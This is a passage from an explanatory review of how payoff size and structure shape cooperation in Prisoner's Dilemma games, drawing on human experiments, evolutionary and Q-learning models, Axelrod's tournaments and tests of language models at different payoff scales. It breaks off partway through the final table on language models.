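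### Payoffs matter more with experience

The 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette shows this clearly. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. Each of the 266 players, all undergraduates at New York University, played under only one of the six combinations. In about 50 minutes, they played between 23 and 77 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. A point was worth 0.6 cents, so each round paid a player between 7 and 30 cents.

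The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game. Later rounds are harder to compare because players' choices depend on what their partners have done, and some games last longer than others. The third column gives the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

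| R | δ | Belief needed | Status of cooperation | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | Never pays | Not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | Equilibrium only | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | Equilibrium only | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | Equilibrium and risk dominant | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | Equilibrium and risk dominant | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | Equilibrium and risk dominant | 57% | 85% |

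In players' first game, δ made no difference to cooperation at R = 32 or R = 48, and at R = 40 players cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer. Over all games, cooperation rates ranged from 10% to 85% and nearly followed the order of the beliefs needed to justify cooperating.

First-round cooperation fell when defection was the only equilibrium action, from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5% in games that began in rounds 111 to 120. Over the same span, it fell from 31% to 22% when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% when cooperation was risk dominant. Experienced players therefore seem to cooperate much only if cooperation is an equilibrium, but neither that nor risk dominance is enough to ensure that they do. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, players cooperated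 less in the last game than in the first. Cooperation reached high levels in every session only when R = 48 and δ = 0.75.

Two rows of the table show why the basin of attraction is a better guide than the equilibrium threshold. People cooperated less in the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 (39%) than in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 (61%). The basin of attraction fits this result, since a player needs more trust to cooperate in the first game (38% against 27%). Judged by the threshold, the first game looks more favourable to cooperation, because its δ is further above the threshold (0.42 against 0.35).

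More practice would probably not have eliminated these differences in cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each player's choices and simulated 1,000 longer sessions for each combination of R and δ. With R = 48, simulated cooperation stayed at around 40% when δ was 0.5 and reached nearly 100% when δ was 0.75.

They also estimated which strategies players used late in the sessions. Always defect and tit-for-tat accounted for about 80% of the data. The estimated share of always defect was 92% in the game least favourable to cooperation and zero in the most favourable, while tit-for-tat rose from 8% to 56%. Hardly anyone played win-stay-lose-shift. Most people who cooperated were therefore prepared to punish defection, as the theory requires. However, many of them used tit-for-tat, whose threat to punish is not credible between two players who want only points.

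### Fifteen papers together

The results of a single experiment may depend on its instructions or its students. In their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. They had co-written six of the papers, but they report that the main results also hold in the other nine.

The pattern from 2011 reappears in the pooled data. In the first game, 51% of players began by cooperating where cooperation was an equilibrium, and 34% did where it was not. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. If the data are split by whether cooperation was risk dominant, the seventh-game figures are 56% and 16%. The gap grew mainly because fewer players cooperated where conditions were unfavourable.

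The survey also estimates the effect of each parameter separately. In a game with g and l both at 0.5, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% among people playing for the first time. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%. Raising g by 1 lowers cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the first game and 16 in the fifteenth, while raising l by 1 lowers it by about 6 and 14. The similar effects of g and l fit the equal weight that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo gave them in their axioms, although the estimate for l in the fifteenth game is imprecise.

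Since l does not affect the equilibrium threshold, its effect on cooperation is further evidence that people worry their partner may defect. The survey includes four games with g = 1 and δ = 0.75, all with an equilibrium threshold of 0.5. In the first round of their seventh game, 59% of players cooperated when l was 0.25, 54% when it was 0.5, 40% when it was 1, and none when it was 8. The game with l = 0.5 is strategically the same as the standard payoffs. Only 20 people played the game with l = 8, but the drop in cooperation is too large for the small sample to explain. A player in that game should cooperate only if the partner is at least 80% likely to do so.

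The survey's data cannot show whether the basin of attraction predicts cooperation better than the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. The two measures have a correlation of −0.92 across the available games, so they nearly always rank games the same way. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that future experiments use payoffs for which the two measures rank games differently.

### When the last round is known

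A player who reasons backwards from a known last round should always defect, whatever the payoffs. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five experiments with a known last round, covering 340 participants, and found that people cooperated more when the game was longer and less when g was higher. A common explanation for the effect of length is that people find it harder to reason backwards through more rounds. But a longer game also gives cooperators more rounds in which to earn R instead of P, while they risk only one bad round against a constant defector.

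Embrey and colleagues ran their own experiment to separate the two explanations. They kept R at 51 and P at 39. In the "difficult" version, T was 87 and S was 5, which gives g = 3 and l = 2.83. In the "easy" version, T was 63 and S was 22, which gives g = 1 and l = 1.42. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, and most participants played thirty games. The formula for the belief a player needs before cooperating is the same as in endless games, except that the number of rounds replaces the average length N.

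They chose the payoffs so that eight rounds of the difficult game and four of the easy one require the same belief.

| Payoffs | Rounds | Belief needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

People cooperated at almost the same rate in the eight-round difficult game and the four-round easy one during the first fifteen games. The rates later differed by 12 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people cooperated because they struggled to reason through many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. With only three sessions of each type, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of length on its own, but the basin of attraction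 explains most of the pattern.

Players learned part of the backward-induction argument. With experience, more of them used what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates up to a chosen round, as long as the partner does too, and then defects for good. In the eight-round easy game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. First-round cooperation rose over the same period, because players also learned not to defect early by mistake or as an experiment. An average over all rounds mixes these two trends, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experience makes people more or less cooperative.

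The payoffs also determined how quickly cooperation unravelled. Embrey and colleagues built a learning model of each participant and used it to simulate much longer sessions. Simulated players of the eight-round easy game still cooperated in early rounds after a thousand games. When the same simulated players faced the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within fifty games.

### Temptation and fear of exploitation

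Many of these experiments cannot show which aspect of the payoffs people respond to. Raising R, as Dal Bó and Fréchette did, lowers both g and l and increases what the pair can earn together. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) changed only R across four games that people played once. As R increased, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, and participants expected more cooperation from each other. Some people may have cooperated because they valued the larger joint gain, and others because they expected their partner to cooperate.

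Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, tried to separate the risk of being exploited from the temptation to exploit the other player. She collected 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and built an index for each motive. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation across one-shot games, and temptation best explained them across games with a fixed number of rounds. One plausible reason is that a careful player loses only one round to exploitation, and that loss matters less when there are more rounds in which to recover it.

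In an article for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that policymakers would probably achieve more by making cooperation less risky than by making defection less tempting. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) later cast doubt on this in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, where they varied Mengel's indices directly in two studies of one-shot games. Temptation reduced cooperation in both studies, and risk had no significant effect in either. Their controlled variation is better evidence about causes, because Mengel compared experiments that also differed in their participants and instructions. But a nonsignificant result does not show that risk has no effect, and the pooled data on repeated games suggest that it matters there.

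In a sequential version of the game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing, so the second mover has no reason to fear exploitation. If the game ends there, the second mover also cannot gain later by cooperating, so their choice to return cooperation reflects how they weigh their own payoff against the other player's.

In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play eight such games with different payoffs. Conditional cooperators are second movers who cooperate if and only if the first mover did. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight games, and most changed strategy from game to game. They were more likely to cooperate conditionally when defecting would gain them less and when it would reduce the first mover's payoff more.

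A simple model of concern for others predicts this. Suppose the second mover counts each point the other player gets as α of a point. After the first mover cooperates, cooperating is worth R + αR and defecting is worth T + αS, so the second mover cooperates if

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Under the standard payoffs, α must be at least 2/3. Lowering T to 4 reduces this minimum to 1/3, and so does lowering S to −3 while leaving T at 5. A lower S can make people more afraid to cooperate first, but it can also make a considerate partner less willing to exploit them.

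The same pattern could also arise if people choose somewhat at random and make more "mistakes" when defection gains them little. In a second study, Baader and colleagues therefore had each participant play 64 games, which let them estimate how randomly each person chose and how much that person cared about others. Most participants gave significant positive weight to other people's payoffs. The researchers conclude that conditional cooperation "is not a fixed trait". Someone who cooperates under one payoff table may defect under another while caring just as much about the other player.

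### Larger and smaller sums of money

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves g, l and the required α unchanged. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette checked whether the scale of each experiment's payoffs helped predict cooperation, and found no significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth game. They also cite an experiment in which Kagel and Schley stated the payoffs in cents instead of dollars. This made the numbers larger without changing the amount of money, and it made no difference to cooperation.

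Most research on larger stakes uses games that people play only once. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) summarises this work. Aranoff and Tedeschi found in a 1968 study of 216 people that larger stakes led to more defection. John List found no important effect of stakes on the American television show *Friend or Foe?*, but two groups of researchers found that contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when they were playing for more money. Results from other kinds of games are also mixed.

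In the final of *Golden Balls*, two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. With a jackpot of 2, the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1 and P = S = 0, so g is 1 and l is 0. The game is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, because stealing is no better than splitting against someone who steals. In her LSE article, Mengel describes the show as a game of low risk and high temptation, and attributes its surprisingly high cooperation to the low risk. The show was not a controlled experiment, so contestants who played for large jackpots may have differed in other ways from those who played for small ones.

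*Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the clearest effect of stakes, which is that people cooperated more when the stakes were lower. The 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students in its three experiments each faced several stakes. Most earlier studies had given different stakes to different people and had found no strong effect.

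In the experiment with students, which Polachek and colleagues describe in detail, each student played 30 anonymous one-shot games for stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen, in random order and without learning the results. They could keep the money or give it to the other player, who received double. For a stake of x, the payoffs are T = 3x, R = 2x, P = x and S = 0, so g and l are 1 at every stake. Yamagishi's co-author Matsumoto reports in *利己主義者は道徳的なバーゲンあさりをする*, a Japanese summary of the paper, that in another of the experiments most people who kept 1,500 yen gave away 300.

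Multiplying the money by ten need not multiply a player's utilities (the numbers that represent everything they care about) by ten, because a feeling such as guilt may stay the same size. Suppose a student values doing the right thing as much as 200 yen, whatever the stake. Adding 200 to both payoffs for cooperating gives these values:

| Stake | T | R | P | S | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
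| 100 yen | 300 | 400 | 100 | 200 | Give, whatever the other does |
| 400 yen | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | Keep, whatever the other does |

The two games are the same in money but not in utility. At 100 yen the student faces no dilemma, because a clear conscience is worth more to them than the money they give up by cooperating. This is the "moral bargain" of the paper's title. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people who see only one stake may feel guilt in proportion to it, so the guilt and the gain from defecting grow together. Someone who sees several stakes can cooperate when the stake is small and defect when it is large. People may also expect others to be more generous with small sums, which would make them more willing to cooperate.

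Extra money can also be worth less to people the more they already have. For someone with savings of 100 whose utility is the square root of their total wealth, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a g of about 0.99 and an l of about 0.50 in utility, almost the same as in money. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 lowers g to 0.77 and raises l to 0.71. The larger stakes make this person less tempted to exploit a cooperator and more concerned about being exploited.

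These effects could also occur in repeated games, but there is less evidence about those games. The survey found no effect of scale, but the experiments it covered used laboratory sums and usually tested each scale on different people. Yamagishi and colleagues' reasoning implies that such comparisons are the least likely to reveal a stake effect.

### Variation that payoffs do not explain

Even the best summary of the payoffs leaves a lot of behaviour unexplained. In Embrey and colleagues' re-analysis of games with a known last round, a regression using the basin of attraction explained about 35% of the variation in first-round choices, and one using g, l and the number of rounds explained 34%. Both regressions also included players' experience and some of their earlier choices, so the payoffs alone explain less. Individual choices between two actions are always hard to predict, but average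 cooperation rates follow the payoffs more closely.

Cooperation rates also vary more than the thresholds suggest. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette includes three combinations of payoffs with δ = 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in all three. In the seventh game, 86% of players began by cooperating when g and l were both 1/3, 35% when both were 2, and 30% when g was 0.5 and l was 3.5. The basin of attraction ranks the three correctly, since cooperating had the higher expected payoff only if a player thought the partner at least 5%, 29% and 35% likely to cooperate, respectively. But most players began by defecting under the last two combinations, although a belief of 35% was enough to favour cooperation in both.

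Part of the remaining variation comes from what happened to players in earlier games. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually faced someone new. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five. Misunderstanding δ is probably not the main reason, since most participants in an earlier experiment gave the exact average when Dal Bó asked how long games would last.

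The length of each game is random, so two groups with the same payoffs and the same δ can develop different habits. *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* (Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer, 2021) uses the survey's data to show that the length of the first few games substantially affects cooperation in later ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that these chance differences matter most when players' initial beliefs are close to the edge of the basin of attraction, where a few good or bad experiences can determine whether cooperating seems worthwhile.

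## How payoffs act on learning algorithms and evolving populations

Rescaling the payoffs can change what a simple learning program does, even though it has no guilt or savings to weigh against them. The program updates its behaviour using a rule that takes in the payoffs and usually contains other numbers, such as a level of randomness, that stay the same when the payoffs grow. Models of evolution work similarly, with payoffs determining which strategies spread through a population.

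### Copying successful strategies

In many evolutionary models, players change strategy by copying each other. A player compares their own payoff, π₁, with the payoff of a randomly chosen role model, π₂, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(π₂ − π₁))).

Researchers call this the Fermi rule, after a physics formula with the same form. The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs make no difference and the player copies half the time. If β is very large, the player nearly always copies someone who earned more and almost never copies someone who earned less.

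Suppose the role model averages 3 points a round, from mutual cooperation, and the player averages 1, from mutual defection.

| Payoffs multiplied by | β | Difference in payoff | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 200 | Almost 100% |

The rule depends on payoffs only through β times the payoff difference, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β, the strength of selection, by ten.

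Han and colleagues used this rule to calculate an evolutionary baseline for their experiment with language models. Their simulated players choose among always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. When the payoffs are tiny, a player's success hardly affects whether others copy it, and all four strategies persist largely by chance. As the payoffs grow, always defect becomes more common until almost the whole population uses it. In all eighty versions of the model, its share was higher with the largest payoffs than with the smallest.

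Stronger selection can also help cooperation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations that could use any strategy based on the previous round, including strategies that cooperate with some probability. Populations of 500 or 1,000 players with a moderate mutation rate spent most of their time cooperating when selection strength, β, was 10 or 100. Efficiency was highest for β between roughly 10 and 5,000, and fell above that range. Whether rescaling payoffs raises or lowers cooperation therefore depends on the available strategies, the population size and the initial strength of selection.

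Replicator dynamics, the standard model of evolution in an infinitely large population, has no such dependence. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. Take grim trigger and always defect under the standard payoffs with δ = 0.75, where Bill's four expected totals were 12, 3, 8 and 4. If a share p of the population plays grim trigger, its advantage over always defect is

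[12p + 3(1 − p)] − [8p + 4(1 − p)] = 5p − 1.

The advantage is zero at p = 20%, the edge of always defect's basin of attraction. Multiplying the payoffs by ten changes the advantage to 50p − 10, which is still zero at p = 20%. The population therefore follows the same path to the same end point, but ten times faster.

### Trial and error without memory

A Q-learner is a reinforcement learner that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of what each action is worth. In the simplest version, it moves the estimate a little towards each payoff it receives:

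Q ← Q + α(payoff − Q).

If the learning rate α is 0.1 and the estimate for defecting is 2, a payoff of 5 raises the estimate to 2.3.

The learner also has to try actions that currently look worse, since it would otherwise never correct a mistaken estimate. One common method is softmax exploration, in which it cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(Q_C − Q_D)/τ)).

Q_C and Q_D are the two estimates, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. This is the Fermi rule with 1/τ in place of β, so multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

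*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) analyses two Boltzmann Q-learners playing each other. The equation for their learning has one part identical to replicator dynamics and another that pulls the learners towards random choice. Larger payoffs strengthen only the first part. At any temperature above zero, the learners settle at a fixed mix of actions that generally differs from the game's Nash equilibrium.

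Their equation is easy to apply to the standard payoffs. If the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating brings 3x points on average and defecting brings 5x + (1 − x), which is 1 + x points more. Two identical learners therefore settle where x = 1/(1 + e^((1 + x)/τ)). At τ = 1, that gives these cooperation rates:

| Payoffs | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 46% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 23% |
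| 50, 30, 10, 0 | Less than 0.01% |

Like Yamagishi's participants, the learners cooperate more when the stakes are lower, but only because small payoffs leave their choices closer to random. The learners don't remember earlier rounds, so they cannot reward cooperation or punish defection.

Another common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes the action with the higher estimate except in a small fraction ε of moves, so only the ranking of the estimates affects the learner's choices. If an experimenter multiplies the payoffs and the starting estimates by the same positive number, every later estimate scales by that number too, and the learner makes the same choices.

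Learners without memory can cooperate under ε-greedy exploration. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated such learners in Prisoner's Dilemmas that differ in the return from cooperating. They learned to defect when the return was small and cooperated in irregular cycles when it was large. The estimated value of cooperating would stay above that of defecting for a while and then drop below it, so both learners would defect. The estimated value of defecting then fell almost at once, and they went back to cooperating. These cycles can look like punishment and forgiveness, although neither learner has any record of what the other did.

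### Learners that remember the last round

A Q-learner with memory keeps separate estimates for each situation, or state. If it remembers one round, there are four states, one for each combination of moves. Its update rule includes the value of the state that follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[payoff + δ × (best estimate in the next state) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the current state, a is the chosen action, and δ is the learner's discount factor, which has the same role as the continuation probability.

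Suppose δ is 0.75, α is 0.1, and the learner estimates that defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 10. It defects, gets 5, and reaches a state whose best action it values at only 4, because its partner now keeps defecting. The expression "payoff + δ × best estimate" comes to 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8, so the estimate falls to 9.8. With repeated updates it approaches 8, the total Bill could expect from defecting on a grim-trigger player. The learner can therefore discover that defection lowers its later payoffs, even if it can't calculate an equilibrium. But its partner is usually learning too, so the value it is trying to estimate keeps changing.

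Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied Q-learners in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had more difficulty against other learners. The Q-learners that could use a longer history and explored for longer did best.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two copies of a Q-learner can move from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift. The copies share one table of estimates, and the result depends on its initial values. The researchers wanted to explain why pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high.

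Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Take the standard table with T lowered to 4, and let δ be 0.6. Constant mutual defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Suppose the learner starts with these estimates:

| Last round | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

If the copies never explore, both begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate of 5 towards 2.5. When it drops below 4, both copies switch to cooperating. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. This gradually lowers the estimate of 7, and when it falls below 6 they start to cooperate every time.

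If the payoffs are multiplied by ten but the starting estimates stay the same, constant defection is worth 25, so the estimate of 5 rises instead of falling. It never drops below 4, so the copies defect forever. The starting estimates are now too low relative to the payoffs for the learner to ever try cooperating.

Without exploration, the two copies always make the same move, so neither receives T or S. Once they explore, one copy sometimes defects alone and gets T. Win-stay-lose-shift can then be a stable outcome of learning only if exploration is rare enough and δ is above g, which again rules out the standard payoffs. With T = 4, g is 0.5, so a δ of 0.6 is high enough. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the learners then reach cooperation with high probability if the learning rate and the exploration rate ε are small. In simulations with payoffs that strongly favoured cooperation, no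 runs became cooperative when ε was 0.2.

The proof depends on both players sharing a table. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) instead simulated pairs of separate Q-learners. It covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration, with 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. It counted learned strategies as cooperative only if they returned to cooperation after mutual defection and did not let one player exploit the other most of the time, which excludes grim trigger.

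Schaefer found a fairly sharp boundary between the payoffs under which learners cooperate and those under which they defect. He located it using replicator dynamics between grim trigger and always defect. He measured the pull towards each strategy by adding up the population's speed across that strategy's basin of attraction, so the measure reflects both the basin's size and how fast the population moves within it. Learners cooperate when the ratio of the pull towards cooperation to the pull towards defection exceeds δ/(1 − δ) times a correction for the learning rate and exploration.

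For the standard payoffs with δ = 0.75, the ratio of the pulls is about 43, while δ/(1 − δ) is 3. But the correction ranged from about 0.3 to about 140 across his settings, so the formula predicts cooperation for some Q-learners and defection for others playing the same game. This is a slight extrapolation, because the standard payoffs lie just outside the range he simulated.

He also compared the learners' cooperation rates with those in the human experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette had pooled. Across 24 combinations of payoffs and δ, the learners' rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of people who had some experience. Q-learners and people therefore tended to cooperate less in the same games, though they may differ in how often they cooperate and why.

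*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the learner. It maps regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection for two Q-learners playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, according to the learning rate and discount factor alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that a reported cooperation rate reflects the learner's architecture and discount factor at least as much as its learning algorithm. Researchers who compare two algorithms without holding the architecture and discount factor fixed cannot attribute a difference in cooperation to the algorithms.

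### How cheap cooperation has to be

Evolutionary researchers usually state their conditions for the donation game, in which a player gives up c so that the other gains b. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least c/b.

That condition lets reciprocators resist a few defectors, but it does not explain how reciprocators could spread among defectors. Nowak and three co-authors addressed this in 2004 with the one-third law. In a large but finite population under weak selection, a single reciprocator has a better-than-random chance of taking over a population of defectors if the basin of attraction of always defect is smaller than one third. Setting p to 1/3 in the earlier formula, N ≥ 1 + g + l(1 − p)/p, shows that games must average more than 1 + g + 2l rounds to meet this condition. For the standard payoffs, the threshold is three rounds, compared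 with 2.5 for risk dominance and two for equilibrium.

The table gives the average length that each condition requires in the donation game.

| c/b | Equilibrium | Risk dominance | One-third law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 rounds | 1.5 rounds | 1.75 rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39 | 58 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 666 | 998 |

Nowak found that cooperation can evolve with c/b as high as 0.997, whereas many earlier simulations had found that it evolves only when c/b is low. At 0.997, two players who cooperate each gain only 0.3% of the benefit per round, and g is about 332. His main simulations assume endless games without discounting. These satisfy all the conditions in the table as long as c is less than b, because a one-time gain from defection doesn't change a player's average payoff over an endless game. It was still uncertain whether an evolving population would find cooperation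 and keep it.

At a c/b of about 0.95, the median payoff rose with population size, from 54% of the maximum with 100 players to 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. In the donation game, these percentages are also cooperation rates.

Mutation explains much of this. A population of defectors keeps defecting until mutation produces enough players similar to tit-for-tat, who do well when they meet each other. In a cooperative population, players who forgive too easily earn as much as stricter ones, so by chance they can become common enough for defectors to exploit. Frequent mutation keeps a large population diverse, which slows this drift. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population cooperated nearly all the time when 0.5% to 5% of updates were mutations. Below 0.01%, it spent more time defecting than cooperating.

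The result also depends on which mutations occur. Nowak's mutations often produce strategies that cooperate almost always or almost never after a given outcome. When he instead drew the probabilities of cooperating uniformly between 0 and 1, evolution reached the maximum payoff in few games. His work shows that reciprocity can evolve even when cooperating greatly reduces a player's immediate payoff, but it is not evidence that reciprocity would evolve in a small population or in short games.

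### When the payoffs also change

In all these models, strategies change while the payoffs stay fixed. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin let both evolve in *Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Games* (2014). Mutations could change the payoffs, for example by increasing how much players invested in cooperation, and larger benefits came with larger costs. Cooperation often collapsed, and the population's average payoff could fall even while the reward for mutual cooperation was rising.

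A donation game shows how this is possible. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation pays 2 and g is 0.5. If the benefit rises to 6 and the cost to 3.5, mutual cooperation pays 2.5, but defection becomes much more tempting because g rises to 1.4. If defectors then take over, everyone gets 0.

*Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* reports a similar process when social connections evolve instead of payoffs. In a cooperative population almost anyone is a good partner, so individuals who form links at random do better and become more common. But random linking gives defectors access to cooperators, and cooperation breaks down.

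The environment can also change the payoffs. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, modelled players who share a renewable resource such as a fishery. In their model, the payoff table is a weighted average of two tables, one for a depleted resource and one for a full resource, and the players' behaviour determines whether the resource recovers.

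Suppose T = 2 + 3n, where n runs from 0 when the resource is depleted to 1 when it is full, and the other payoffs keep their standard values. The game is a Stag Hunt while n is below 1/3 and becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma above that. Cooperation may therefore restore the resource and so bring back the temptation to defect. Mandal and colleagues found that the resource and the players' strategies can follow a stable cycle. They also studied how far an institution could prevent depletion by rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors.

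Cooperation can also become easier when players' behaviour changes the payoffs. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) let players' past actions determine which game they play next, and found that this can substantially lower the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation. If defection leads to a less valuable game, a defector loses something even when the partner never retaliates.

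*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studied reinforcement learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with this kind of feedback. Without exploration, learners that gave enough weight to future payoffs could maintain cooperation but did not necessarily recover it after a collapse. With weak exploration, they reached cooperation from only about half of the starting points. Too little exploration could leave these learners stuck near defection, whereas too much prevented cooperation among Bertrand and colleagues' learners.

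### Tit-for-tat in other tournaments

Axelrod's tournaments involved no learning or evolution, but their results also depended on the other strategies present. Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the original code of the 63 programs in his second tournament and ran it 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers might well have produced a different winner.

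Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a library of 209 others. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. It was hard to beat while most of the field came from the original tournament, where the average cooperation rate was 75%. Many of the people who entered that tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won an earlier one, and had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

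Tit-for-tat did much worse in a more varied field. When all 272 programs played each other, it missed the top sixteen, and Borufsen's program came sixteenth. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen automatically instead of writing their rules by hand. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never won. When Knight and colleagues introduced mistakes into the original field by reversing 1% of moves, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead.

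These reanalyses provide strong evidence about entrants and mistakes but little about payoffs. Knight and colleagues reproduced the tournament with Axelrod's original payoffs, and *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* also uses them. Apart from the simulations by Kretz that Rapoport and colleagues cite, little evidence shows which strategies would win under other payoffs.

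Even a very small tournament can have a different winner if T changes. Suppose tit-for-tat, always defect and always cooperate each play 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of themselves. Their total scores are:

| | T = 5 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1,399 | 1,399 |
| Always defect | 1,404 | 1,203 |
| Always cooperate | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With the standard payoffs, always defect wins narrowly because it scores 1,000 points against the unconditional cooperator. Lowering T to 4 reduces that to 800, and tit-for-tat wins easily. If T stays at 5 but a grim-trigger program is added, tit-for-tat and grim trigger tie for first place with 1,999 points each, and always defect gets 1,608.

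## Language models when only the scale of the payoffs changes

Rescaling the payoffs affects a Q-learner because other numbers in its learning rule, such as the temperature, stay the same. When the payoffs in a language model's prompt are rescaled, the rest of the prompt also stays the same. But if the model's choices only maximise its points, its cooperation rate should not change at all, which is a more precise prediction than most experiments on language models have to test.

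### Five models at ten scales

Han and colleagues tested the effect of payoff scale on five models: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B-A22B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They multiplied their penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten different numbers, ranging from 0.01, which gave penalties of 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 in the prompt, to 1,000, which gave 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000.

Each model played against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic, and was told that the game would last ten rounds. The prompt gave each player a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and did not reveal the partner's. Each combination of model, language and multiplier had 40 games, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

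The table shows cooperation rates at five of the ten multipliers. The last two columns give the difference between a model's highest and lowest rates, in percentage points.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Range, all ten multipliers | Range, multipliers from 1 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 40% | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 24.3 | 10.4 |
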